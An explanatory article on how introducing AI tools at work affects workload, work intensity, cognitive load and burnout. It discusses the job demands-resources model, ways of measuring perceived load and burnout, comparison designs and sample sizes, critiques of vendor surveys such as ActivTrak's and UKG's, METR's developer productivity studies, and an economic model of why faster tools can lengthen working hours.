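# Introducing AI at work without overloading staff: workload, mental strain and burnout

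## What workload, strain and burnout mean when AI enters a workplace

Employers bring artificial intelligence (AI) into offices, clinics and software teams largely to save time. The tools draft text, summarise documents, look up information and write code, and most users report that they speed up some tasks. Doing those tasks faster does not necessarily leave people with less work, as a small example shows.

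An analyst works 40 hours a week and writes ten reports, each taking four hours. Her employer gives her an AI assistant, a tool that answers questions or drafts text on request. A report now takes two hours, including the time she spends instructing the tool and checking the result. This frees 20 hours a week, which can be used in five ways.

| Where the 20 hours go | The analyst's week afterwards |
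|---|---|
| More reports | Twenty reports in 40 hours |
| Other tasks | Ten reports in 20 hours, plus 20 hours of work she did not do before |
| Better quality | Ten reports at four hours each, with more analysis in every one |
| Fewer staff | A colleague leaves, and she writes the colleague's ten reports as well as her own, in 40 hours |
| Shorter hours | Ten reports in 20 hours, and then she goes home |

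The tool is equally fast in every row, but she works fewer hours only in the last. Her week is the same under "more reports" and "fewer staff", although the employer gets more output in the first case and a smaller wage bill in the second. Often nobody deliberately chooses how to use the saved time. In a survey by BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on this kind of change, 42% of regular AI users in frontline jobs said they saved at least a full workday each week, while 66% said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time.

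Without such guidance, most of the time saved seems to go back into work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, all in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Of those who used chatbots, 85% moved saved time to other job tasks and about 30% put it back into the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, got more positive answers from about 80,000 workers in eight countries. Depending on the country, 21% to 45% of AI users took on other tasks, 26% to 36% improved the quality of their current ones and 25% to 33% did more of the same. But 19% to 34% also named a better work-life balance, and Indeed lists leaving work earlier among the results. The two surveys covered different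 countries, years and occupations, which may explain part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard also checked the survey answers against official records, found no change in hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

Staff cuts appear to be the rarest of the five so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US government survey of businesses that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Among firms using AI, 66% used it to support people in their tasks and 2% reported reductions in employment. However, employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into more of their business functions.

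### Workload, intensity, cognitive load and burnout

Workload is the amount and difficulty of the work that an employer expects of a person in the time available. Work intensity is the effort that each hour of work takes. If the analyst now writes twenty reports in an unchanged 40-hour week, her timesheet looks the same, but she has twice as many subjects to understand and conclusions to defend, and she has lost the slower stretches of drafting between them. In the Straits Times opinion article *Why AI's gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), Jennifer Jordan calls this "compressed intensity" and describes days that break up into cycles of prompting, checking and revising.

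Cognitive load is the demand a task places on attention and working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. It can stay the same or rise even when a task takes less time. Jordan's example is a lawyer who spends half an hour looking for the one clause in an AI-drafted contract that could create a legal liability. Drafting the contract by hand would have taken longer, but much of that work would have been routine, while none of the searching is. Survey answers fit this. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, found that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort.

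Some workers use the term "AI brain fry" for the mental fatigue that sets in when dealing with AI exceeds their cognitive capacity. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* describes a BCG survey of nearly 1,500 US employees, some of whom reported mental fog, headaches and slower decisions, particularly when they managed several AI systems at once. Brain fry is an acute form of strain, the toll that work takes on a person. Employers should take it seriously, but it is not yet burnout.

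Burnout has a stricter meaning. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, defines it as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". It has three dimensions:

- exhaustion, or a feeling that one's energy has run out;
- growing mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it;
- reduced professional efficacy, meaning that the person gets less done or does it less well.

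The organisation classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. Tiredness after a hard day doesn't meet the definition, because the stress behind it is not chronic and exhaustion is only one of the three dimensions. For example, an analyst who is worn out on Friday but interested in her reports again on Monday is not burnt out. She may be burnt out if she has stopped caring whether the reports are right, even if she sleeps well and delivers all twenty.

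Much of the research cited as evidence on AI and burnout concerns something milder than burnout or only related to it. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026), a systematic review of 43 studies, found that only 20 had measured burnout or one of its established dimensions. The other 23 covered related matters such as job stress, job insecurity and general well-being, and the review kept the two groups separate.

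### The same tool as a demand and as a resource

*The job demands-resources model of burnout* (Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues, 2001) introduced the usual framework for explaining why one team wears out with a tool that another team likes. The model sorts working conditions into two groups. Job demands are the parts of a job that require sustained effort and so take a physical or psychological toll, such as a heavy workload, time pressure or uncertainty. Job resources are the parts that help a person reach the goals of the work, lower its demands or let the person learn and grow. Examples are control over how to do the work, training and support from the organisation. Strain arises when the demands exceed the resources available to meet them.

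Demerouti and colleagues tested the model on 374 people in human services, industry and transport, using ratings of working conditions from both the workers and outside observers. High demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly to disengagement, the mental distance in the World Health Organization's definition. An employer who monitors only the volume of work will therefore miss people who are disengaging because they lack help or a say in their work.

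Resources also reduce the effect of demands on burnout. *Job demands-resources theory* (2017), a review of the model's first years, presents evidence of this for various resources and demands. Control is especially important in an older model by the sociologist Robert Karasek, in which high demands produce strain when workers have little control. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that when a tool gives workers more autonomy or better support for their judgement, strain can fall even though demands stay high.

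Suppose two analysts get the same AI assistant, and it saves them the same amount of time per report. The first decides which reports to use it on, had a quiet fortnight to learn it, and throws away poor drafts. For her, the tool is a resource. The second has been told to use it for everything, learns it in the evenings, and knows that her next appraisal will take her AI use into account. She has more to learn, check and answer for, and her quota has gone from ten reports to twenty.

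*From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) surveyed 442 software developers and modelled how AI adoption, demands, resources and burnout were related. AI adoption was associated with more burnout through higher workload and more pressure from the organisation, which was measured with statements such as "My performance evaluations depend on how effectively I use AI tools". Autonomy and resources for learning were associated with less burnout. One participant seemed productive, describing moving fast and getting through mountains of work with AI, but added, "I am losing my passion for the work".

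The survey captured a single moment, so people who were already burnt out may have perceived more pressure around them. The participants were volunteers, 90% of them men, recruited largely through open-source software projects. Fang and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern across occupations that fits the model. Tools that assist people were generally associated with lower burnout or exhaustion, mostly in healthcare. Studies of these tools include three randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Two of the three tested ambient scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Systems that monitor workers or hand out their tasks were associated with more burnout or related strain, but only in observational studies, where other differences between workplaces could be responsible.

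The link between AI and burnout varies even within medicine. One study in the review covered 6,726 radiologists in China and found that those who used AI had about 20% higher odds of burnout. An AI scribe relieves a doctor of paperwork, whereas image-reading software may give a radiologist one more opinion to weigh against the scan. This could plausibly explain the difference, but a one-off survey cannot establish that it does.

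Researchers were studying strain from workplace technology, which they call technostress, long before chatbots. As *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises the field, the stress comes from technology that overloads people, is complex or uncertain, intrudes on them, makes them insecure or keeps changing. Much depends on how each person appraises those demands and what means they have to cope. All of this applies to AI too. The paper adds that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, can unsettle people's professional identity because it takes over activities in which they exercise their expertise, something earlier office software rarely did. Jordan quotes an executive in one of her classes as saying, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all". By Jordan's account, he found it hard to see where he still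 fitted in as machines took over more of the tasks that had defined his job, which she distinguishes from ordinary burnout.

### How many people use AI at work, and what kind

About 55% of US workers have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 common tasks, according to a March 2026 survey reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites a November 2025 survey of individuals in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

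Figures for businesses are much lower. Only 17% to 20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The numbers are compatible because most firms are tiny, but most people work in larger ones. Allen notes that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and provide over half of the jobs. Large firms also use AI the most. Some staff use AI without their employer's knowledge, so a manager who believes that AI has not yet reached a department may be mistaken.

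Most of this is still done with AI assistants. A person asks for something, gets an answer within seconds or minutes, reads it and asks again, and so follows every step. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself and returns a result for a person to review. If the analyst's employer replaces her assistant with an agent, she may no longer draft reports. Instead, she would set the task, wait, and then review a finished report without having followed its reasoning as it developed. While she waits, she could start a second agent on another report, and a third. Her hours may stay the same, but she would put more of her effort into supervising and less into writing.

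Workers have begun delegating whole tasks to AI, but the shift is incomplete. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. In most cases, however, AI still did only part of a task. Delegation was most common in designing software and computer systems, but even there only 10% of the people who did such work had handed most or all of it to AI. Technology workers are further along. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 of them by the programming site Stack Overflow, which found that the use of agents had risen sharply within a year, although most organisations still limited what agents may do on their own.

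In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), 16% of 20,000 AI users in ten countries were advanced users, who ran agents on multi-step work, among other things. When asked which human skills matter more as AI does more, half of all respondents chose quality control of AI output, the most common answer. Microsoft sells such agents and surveyed only people who already use AI, so the 16% can't be applied to the whole workforce.

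Most of the large studies of working hours cover the AI assistants of 2023 and 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about chatbots in the last two months of each of those years and followed their hours and earnings up to December 2024. They found that hours did not change. This is strong evidence about people who prompt a chatbot and read its reply, but employers cannot use it to predict the hours of someone who spends the day reviewing the work of several agents.

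## Measuring workload before and after AI is introduced

The large studies mostly cover other occupations and older tools, so an employer that wants to know how AI affects its own staff has to take its own measurements, starting before anyone gets the tool. Six months into a rollout, few people can reliably say how long a report used to take them or how many evenings they used to work.

| What to record | Where to get it | What it misses |
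|---|---|---|
| Hours, including evenings and weekends | Timesheets, or a diary that staff keep for two ordinary weeks | How hard each hour was, and worrying about work at home |
| Task mix | Counts of finished tasks by type, from the diary or a ticket system | Whether the tasks were difficult or worth doing |
| Errors and rework | Returned documents, complaints, corrections, colleagues' reviewing time | Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet |
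| Perceived load | The NASA Task Load Index, after typical tasks | How many such tasks fill the day |
| Burnout | A validated questionnaire, before rollout and again some months later | What caused a change, and any change within days |

No single measure is enough. The analyst who went from ten reports a week to twenty works 40 hours in both cases, so only the task mix shows what changed for her. Rework often falls to someone other than the person using the tool. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but an employer that counted only output would have missed that reviewing time, bugs per developer and incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains.

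### Perceived load: the NASA Task Load Index

The standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels comes from the US space agency, where Sandra Hart developed it in the 1980s for people operating complex machines. NASA calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales:

- mental demand, or how much thinking the task took;
- physical demand;
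- temporal demand, or how rushed the pace felt;
- performance, or how well the person thinks the task went;
- effort, or how hard the person had to work to do it that well;
- frustration, which includes feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed.

Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number means a heavier load. On the performance scale, 0 therefore means a good result and 100 a poor one, which respondents easily mix up. The original NASA manual combines the six ratings in a weighted average. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, an evaluation of hospital infusion pumps, reports that most users now take an unweighted average, known as the raw score, because it is quicker.

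The average can hide changes in the individual ratings. Suppose the analyst rates writing a report by hand at 55 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 50 for temporal demand, 25 for performance, 55 for effort and 45 for frustration. With the AI assistant, she rates it 70, 10, 65, 30, 50 and 15, in the same order. Both sets average 40, so a manager who sees only the average would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the task has become more mentally demanding, more rushed and less frustrating.

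The index also has no threshold above which a load is too heavy. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, a test of the questionnaire on patient monitoring, cautions that raw scores need comparison values and that a true validation would check them against physical signs such as heart rate. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) grades the questionnaire at 38% against guidelines for developing questionnaires. The index is still useful for comparing the same people on the same kind of task before and after a change, if they answer the same version each time. However, it rates a task rather than a whole job, so the analyst might give every report a 40 and still be exhausted by the twentieth.

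### Burnout questionnaires, and why activity logs can't replace them

Measuring burnout requires a separate questionnaire. The Maslach Burnout Inventory asks how often a person has certain feelings about work. It covers exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy, the same three dimensions as the World Health Organization's definition, but it is fairly long and the publisher charges for it. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is free and asks about exhaustion in life generally, at work and in dealing with clients, but it leaves out cynicism and efficacy. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory covers exhaustion and disengagement but not efficacy. It would identify an analyst who sleeps well but no longer cares whether her reports are right, whereas the Copenhagen inventory could miss her.

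Researchers often measure burnout with something shorter than a full questionnaire. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that one had used the Copenhagen questionnaire, one the Oldenburg and none the full Maslach. Several relied on shorter scales made for doctors, and two on a single question. A short scale is better than nothing, but its percentage of "burnt-out" staff can't be compared with a percentage from another scale. Burnout comes from chronic stress, so a survey six weeks after rollout may mostly pick up relief or excitement about a new tool. Repeating it at six and twelve months gives a better idea of whether burnout has changed.

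Software that logs computer activity records which programs a person has open, when the person starts and stops, and how long each stretch of activity lasts. These records can show long hours, which are a risk factor for burnout, but not exhaustion, cynicism or a sense of no longer being good at the job, because none of these has a fixed pattern of computer use. Somebody who has given up may well log off at five every day and look healthier in the data than a colleague who is absorbed in a project.

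### Choosing a comparison

Scores from before and after rollout show whether something changed, but an employer also needs to know what would have happened without AI to tell whether AI caused the change.

The simplest design measures the same people before and after the tool is introduced, without a comparison group. Anything else that changed in the meantime can look like an effect of the tool. If accountants answer a workload survey in the busiest month of the year and again in a quiet one, their scores will improve whatever software they use. Scores also tend to improve if the tool goes first to the most overloaded team, because an exceptionally bad period tends to be followed by a more normal one.

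Burnout can also appear to fall because burnt-out employees stop answering the survey. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are burnt out and nobody's condition changes, but half of those 40 are too tired to fill in the second survey. Only 20 of the 80 replies then come from burnt-out people, so burnout seems to have dropped from 40% to 25%. Comparing only people who answered both surveys removes this error, but may still leave out those who got worse.

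Four studies of ambient scribes in a review by Gong and colleagues had no control group and reported that burnout fell by between 7 and 26 percentage points. The review rated all four at serious risk of bias. The largest followed 1,430 clinicians for 42 days and had a survey response rate of 62%. These tools may well help, and randomised trials also suggest that they do, but the size of the drop in such studies is not reliable enough to promise to a board.

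Comparing AI users with non-users at a single point in time is quicker than measuring before and after, but usually worse. UKG's *Frontline Workers Who Use AI the Most Are Burned Out the Least* (2025) reports a survey of 8,200 frontline workers in ten countries, in which 41% of those who used AI reported burnout, against 54% of those who did not. UKG, which sells AI software for managing staff, ran the survey between May and July 2025. The results can look more recent because Davison's *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (2026) reprinted them in August 2026 without the original date.

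The release also gives an overall burnout rate of 76%, but the overall rate for two groups at 41% and 54% would have to fall between those two numbers. The three figures must come from different questions or different groups of people, and UKG does not explain which.

Self-selection is a larger problem. People were not randomly assigned to use AI, and whatever led them to use it may also affect burnout. Workers with energy to spare are more likely to try something new, and a well-run employer may provide both good tools and manageable workloads. Either could make AI users look less burned out even if AI made no difference. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the most overloaded people turn to AI for relief.

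Differences between countries could explain the whole gap. In UKG's survey, 84% of frontline workers in India used AI, compared with 27% in Canada. Suppose two countries have those rates of use and 1,000 workers each, and AI has no effect on anyone. The burnout rate is 36% in the first country and 58% in the second.

| | First country | Second country | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 302 of 840 burnt out | 157 of 270 burnt out | 459 of 1,110, or 41% |
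| Non-users | 58 of 160 burnt out | 423 of 730 burnt out | 481 of 890, or 54% |

This example gives the same two percentages as UKG's survey, even though the tool in it has no effect. The burnout rates are invented, so the example doesn't prove that differences between countries explain UKG's result, but the survey can't rule that out. Workday (2026), which also sells software to personnel departments, similarly went beyond its evidence when it announced that AI "is easing burnout" based on a survey of 2,150 employees in seven countries.

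A staggered rollout is often the best design an ordinary employer can manage. Licences and training places rarely reach everyone at once, so the employer can draw lots to decide which teams start in January, April and July. Everybody answers the same questions each quarter. Between January and April, answers from the teams still waiting show the effects of the season, a reorganisation or a new boss without the tool. The review by Gong and colleagues includes one such trial, in which 66 clinicians received an AI scribe in stages and reported less exhaustion and disengagement. The reviewers still had some concerns about the trial, because conditions can change between stages and participants knew when they had the tool. Once the last team has started, no teams are left for comparison, so measuring slow effects such as burnout requires a long wait between stages.

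In a randomised trial, the comparison group goes without the tool until the study ends. The strongest such trial in the review assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or a control group for 12 weeks. Work exhaustion fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 4, a modest but credible improvement. Even with randomisation, staff know whether they have the tool, and those without it may borrow a colleague's or resent the wait.

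### How many people a comparison needs

Small comparisons miss real changes. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest change worth detecting, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores normally spread. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

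Researchers have found an effect of about 0.34 standard deviations among software developers using AI. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is roughly 7 points. For a shift of this size, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.1156, or about 136 people in each group and 272 in all. For a shift half as large, the number quadruples to about 543 per group. If only 60% of staff answer, the employer has to invite 227 per group to get 136 replies.

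Assigning whole teams requires more people than assigning individuals, because teammates share a manager, deadlines and moods, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated people. The number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of ten and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 197 people, or 20 teams.

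A survey before rollout again reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for differences that already existed. Gong and colleagues assumed in their calculations that a person's before and after scores correlate at 0.7. If that holds and individuals are randomly assigned, about 70 people per group are enough.

Many employers have far fewer staff than that. With 20 people in each group, a comparison can reliably detect only a very large shift, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. So a result of "no significant difference" in a company of 40 is no evidence that the tool is harmless, and managers there will learn more from long conversations with the staff concerned.

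### A worked misreading: ActivTrak's March 2026 report

Even a very large dataset can mislead. ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for monitoring work on computers, published findings from 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. For 10,584 of these employees, it compared the 180 days before they began using AI with the 180 days after. Time spent rose in every category of work it measured, by 27% to 346%, including 104% for email and 145% for chat.

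The press took this as proof that AI makes more work. Burleigh (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* that AI had not saved users time in any category.

The same release says that the average workday in the full dataset shrank by 2% between 2023 and 2025, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. If every part of a day of 8 hours 44 minutes grew by 27%, the smallest of the increases, the day would last 11 hours 5 minutes. ActivTrak's other figures for AI users point to a much smaller increase. According to the trade site HRTech Edge, the company's 2025 report found that AI users worked only 8 minutes longer a day.

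Several things could explain the mismatch:

- The 10,584 people are about 6% of the full dataset and may be unusual. Some may have started using AI when they changed jobs or took on a big project.
- The measured categories may cover only part of the day. Time could have moved into them from meetings, paper or programs that the software did not classify.
- The percentages may be averages of each person's change. If one worker's email time goes from 10 minutes to 30 and another's from 60 to 40, the total is still 70 minutes, yet the average change is a rise of 83%.
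- The earlier 180 days may be incomplete for some people, for example because they had only just joined.

The release does not give enough detail to choose among them. It also reports no comparison group for this result, although it compares users with non-users on focused time and on what it calls healthy patterns of work. The omission matters because collaboration time rose by 34% across the whole dataset, so some of the increase in chat and email might have happened without AI. The figures show only that people in this subset logged more time in the measured programs after they took up AI. They do not show that each email took longer, that AI caused the rise or that anybody's total workload grew by 27%.

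The good news in the release also needs careful interpretation. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) announces that "Burnout is down", and the company's "burnout risk" indicator fell by 22%, to 5% of employees. But the indicator is based on activity data, and nobody asked those employees how they felt. The lower figure may mean that fewer people work very long days, which would be welcome.

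The weekend figures can also be misread. Productive time on Saturdays rose by 46% to 4 hours 37 minutes. ActivTrak calls this a structural shift, not the work of a few workaholics. An average that high almost certainly covers only people who worked on Saturdays. According to HRTech Edge, the 2025 report found that 5% of employees work weekends.

A few months later, ActivTrak drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) analysed data from 120,620 ActivTrak users and wrote that deep use of AI "drives shorter workdays", because the heaviest users worked 6 hours 46 minutes a day and moderate users 7 hours 5 minutes. The heaviest users were 2% of the group and chose their own habits, so this comparison has the same problem as UKG's. Both articles also suit a firm that sells measurement, and the March release warns of a growing "AI measurement gap". Employers need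 not discard the data, but they should ask any such supplier for the comparison group, the average change in minutes and the definition of each indicator.

### Why staff cannot say how much faster they are

Asking people how much time AI saves them is easy, and most company surveys do it. The best-known evidence against relying on the answers is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It involved 16 software developers who knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

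The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and experts working on familiar code, so it should not be quoted as a fact about AI today. The more lasting lesson is that these experts misjudged their own speed, even shortly after doing the work. Their estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The reason is less clear, but waiting for a draft may feel shorter than writing one.

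METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. By February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first study and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay than in the first study probably kept others away. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

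AI agents made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Any employer whose staff use agents will meet this problem, so it makes more sense to record each person's total hours and finished work for the week than to time single tasks.

Reports of speed can also mislead when they are accurate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers on how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed. The task mix belongs in the records because a team can save hours on work that it would never have done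 before. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they had learned to distrust their impressions.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people being reluctant to work without AI by giving it to every participant. The pilot randomly assigned participants to a newer or an older model and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares two models and doesn't measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it. An employer can use the same method to help decide whether an upgrade is worth another round of disruption.

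Staff surveys are still worth running because only staff can say whether they feel rushed, tired or less interested in their work. For measuring time saved, timing a small sample of tasks, chosen in advance, with and without AI is more reliable than asking many people for their opinions.

### Privacy and the strain of being measured

Measuring workload takes time and can worry staff, so it adds to the demands of a rollout. Participants in METR's survey complained that its length tired them, even though METR paid about 70% of them, $200 on average. Employees who answer an unpaid questionnaire at the end of a full day will have less patience. Most teams will probably give careful answers to no more than six questions on workload after a few typical tasks, and one burnout questionnaire two or three times a year. They should answer these during working hours, with another task removed to make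 time.

Continuous logging takes no staff time but may burden staff more in other ways. Fang and colleagues linked monitoring to more strain, and AI-based monitoring may also lengthen hours. An employer who installs it to check on well-being could therefore make well-being worse. People also adapt to what the software counts. If they think an inactive screen looks bad, they will keep it active, which makes the log less accurate and the monitoring more stressful.

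Burnout answers are especially sensitive, because an employee may reasonably fear that admitting to exhaustion will affect a promotion or a place on the next redundancy list. Some precautions make honest answers likelier:

- Someone outside the line of management, such as an occupational health service, collects the answers and holds the names.
- Each person uses a private code, so that the two surveys can be matched without a manager knowing who wrote what.
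- Managers see results only for groups of, say, ten or more.
- Staff know before the first survey what the data are for, who will see them and when they will be deleted.
- No answer or activity record feeds into appraisals.

A falling response rate is the earliest sign that the measurement is going wrong, especially if it falls fastest in the busiest teams. Other signs are suspiciously good scores in one manager's department, and timesheet hours that stay flat while late-evening messages increase. The numbers may look better as conditions get worse, so the employer should talk to the team before reporting an improvement.

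## Predicting what AI will do to working hours

The largest studies of AI and working hours seem to disagree. In American time diaries, exposure to AI is associated with longer working weeks. Official Danish records show no change in the hours of people who use chatbots. In a randomised trial at 66 large firms, office workers who used an AI assistant spent less time working outside regular hours. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different kinds of hours, in different years and at different employers. A simple economic model helps make sense of the results by showing how a faster tool can lengthen the working day.

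### How a faster tool can lead to more work

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, adapt a standard model of pay that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. An employer pays a worker to produce something but can't observe how hard she tries. It sees only her output, which also depends on luck, so it pays her a fixed sum plus a share of that output. In an office job, the share might be a bonus, a commission or the better chance of promotion that comes with good results. Her effort depends on four quantities:

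- p, her productivity, or how much each unit of effort adds to output;
- c, the cost of effort, or how quickly extra effort becomes tiring or takes up time she values;
- r, her risk aversion, or how much she dislikes pay that depends on luck;
- s², the noise, or the variance in output that is due to luck.

If she puts in effort a, she produces p × a on average and receives the share b of it. A little more effort earns her b × p per unit and costs her c × a, so she stops where the two are equal:

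a = b × p ÷ c

The employer chooses b. A larger share makes her work harder, but it also exposes her pay to luck, and she wants compensation for that. The best share is the one that creates the most value after subtracting the costs of effort and risk:

p × a − ½ × c × a² − ½ × r × b² × s²

Putting her choice of a into this expression and solving for b gives

b = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × s² ÷ p²)

The paper's appendix omits p², which is correct only when p is 1. The table uses the full formula, with c set to 1 throughout.

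| Situation | Worker's share b | Effort a |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: p = 1 and r × s² = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI raises productivity to 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Better monitoring halves the noise | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both at once | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| AI lowers the value of her effort, to p = 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Only the direction of each change matters, because the scale is arbitrary and an effort of 0.50 does not mean half a working week. A 20% gain in productivity raises effort by about 42%. If her share stayed at 0.50, effort would rise only to 0.60, because each unit of effort now earns her more. Effort rises further because the employer ties more of her pay to output now that her effort matters more relative to luck.

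Monitoring has a similar effect without making anybody faster. If software lets an employer measure an employee's contribution more accurately, her pay depends less on luck, so the employer can raise her share and she works harder. This doesn't apply to self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, although a more productive tool would still give them a reason to work more.

People who become better off want more free time, which usually works against longer hours. Economists call this an income effect, and it occurs only if the worker receives some of the gain. After the costs of effort and risk, the employer and the worker together create a value of 0.25 when p is 1 and 0.42 when p is 1.2. A worker with good offers elsewhere can demand part of the extra 0.17 and take some of it as shorter hours. If she has no such offers, the employer only has to pay her enough to stop her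 leaving. That pay compensates her for the additional effort and risk but leaves her no better off, so she has no reason to want more leisure. The same can happen when competition forces an employer to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices.

The simplest version of the model has no income effect, so Jiang and colleagues add one in an extension. In that extension, better outside options usually reduce working time, but not under every set of assumptions.

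The model also assumes that the employer can always use more output. If the analyst's company needs exactly ten reports a week, an eleventh is worth nothing, and a faster tool leaves her with time to spare. Jiang and colleagues use the length of the workday as a stand-in for effort, but someone whose hours are fixed can only respond by working more intensely.

### What American time diaries show

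Jiang and colleagues tested these predictions on the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask people how they spent each 15 minutes of the previous day. The answers can include work that isn't recorded on a timesheet, such as an hour on a presentation after dinner. The sample covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 between 2004 and 2023. It excludes the technology industry because the study is about people who use AI, not those who develop it.

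The diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, so the study relies on AI exposure, a score for how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. To test the effect of ChatGPT, it uses an existing score based on which tasks people could do better with ChatGPT. For the full period, Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents.

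They report most results for an interquartile rise in exposure, from an occupation at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th. Between 2022 and 2023, such a rise was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. Over the full period, it was associated with 2.25 more hours of work. These figures come from the December 2025 draft and differ from those in earlier drafts.

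Some of the 2.25 hours probably reflects differences between occupations that have nothing to do with AI. Management analysts are near the top of the exposure scale and barbers and meat packers are near the bottom, and their hours would presumably differ without any AI. When Jiang and colleagues compared people within the same occupation as its exposure changed over the years, the effect was 1.15 hours, about half as large. This smaller estimate is also for a 50-percentile change in exposure, which few occupations are likely to undergo.

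Within occupations, people lost about 0.9 hours a week of leisure away from screens for the same rise in exposure, while time spent on television and computer games hardly changed. If the effect is real, the extra work is replacing activities that help people recover, so it could add more strain than an hour or so a week would suggest.

The ChatGPT estimate needs more caution than the long-run one. It is based on 8,148 people who each described one day, which the researchers multiplied by seven to get a weekly figure. The reported precision implies a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours. The data also cover only one year after ChatGPT appeared, when few people were using it much. According to figures cited in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), American adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024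 and mid-2026. That would be 1.4 to 2.2 hours of the 35.2 that people in the diary study worked on average. ChatGPT alone seems unlikely to explain 3.75 extra hours a week in its first year, although people in exposed occupations use AI more than these figures suggest, and a tool can lengthen the day in ways other than the time spent using it.

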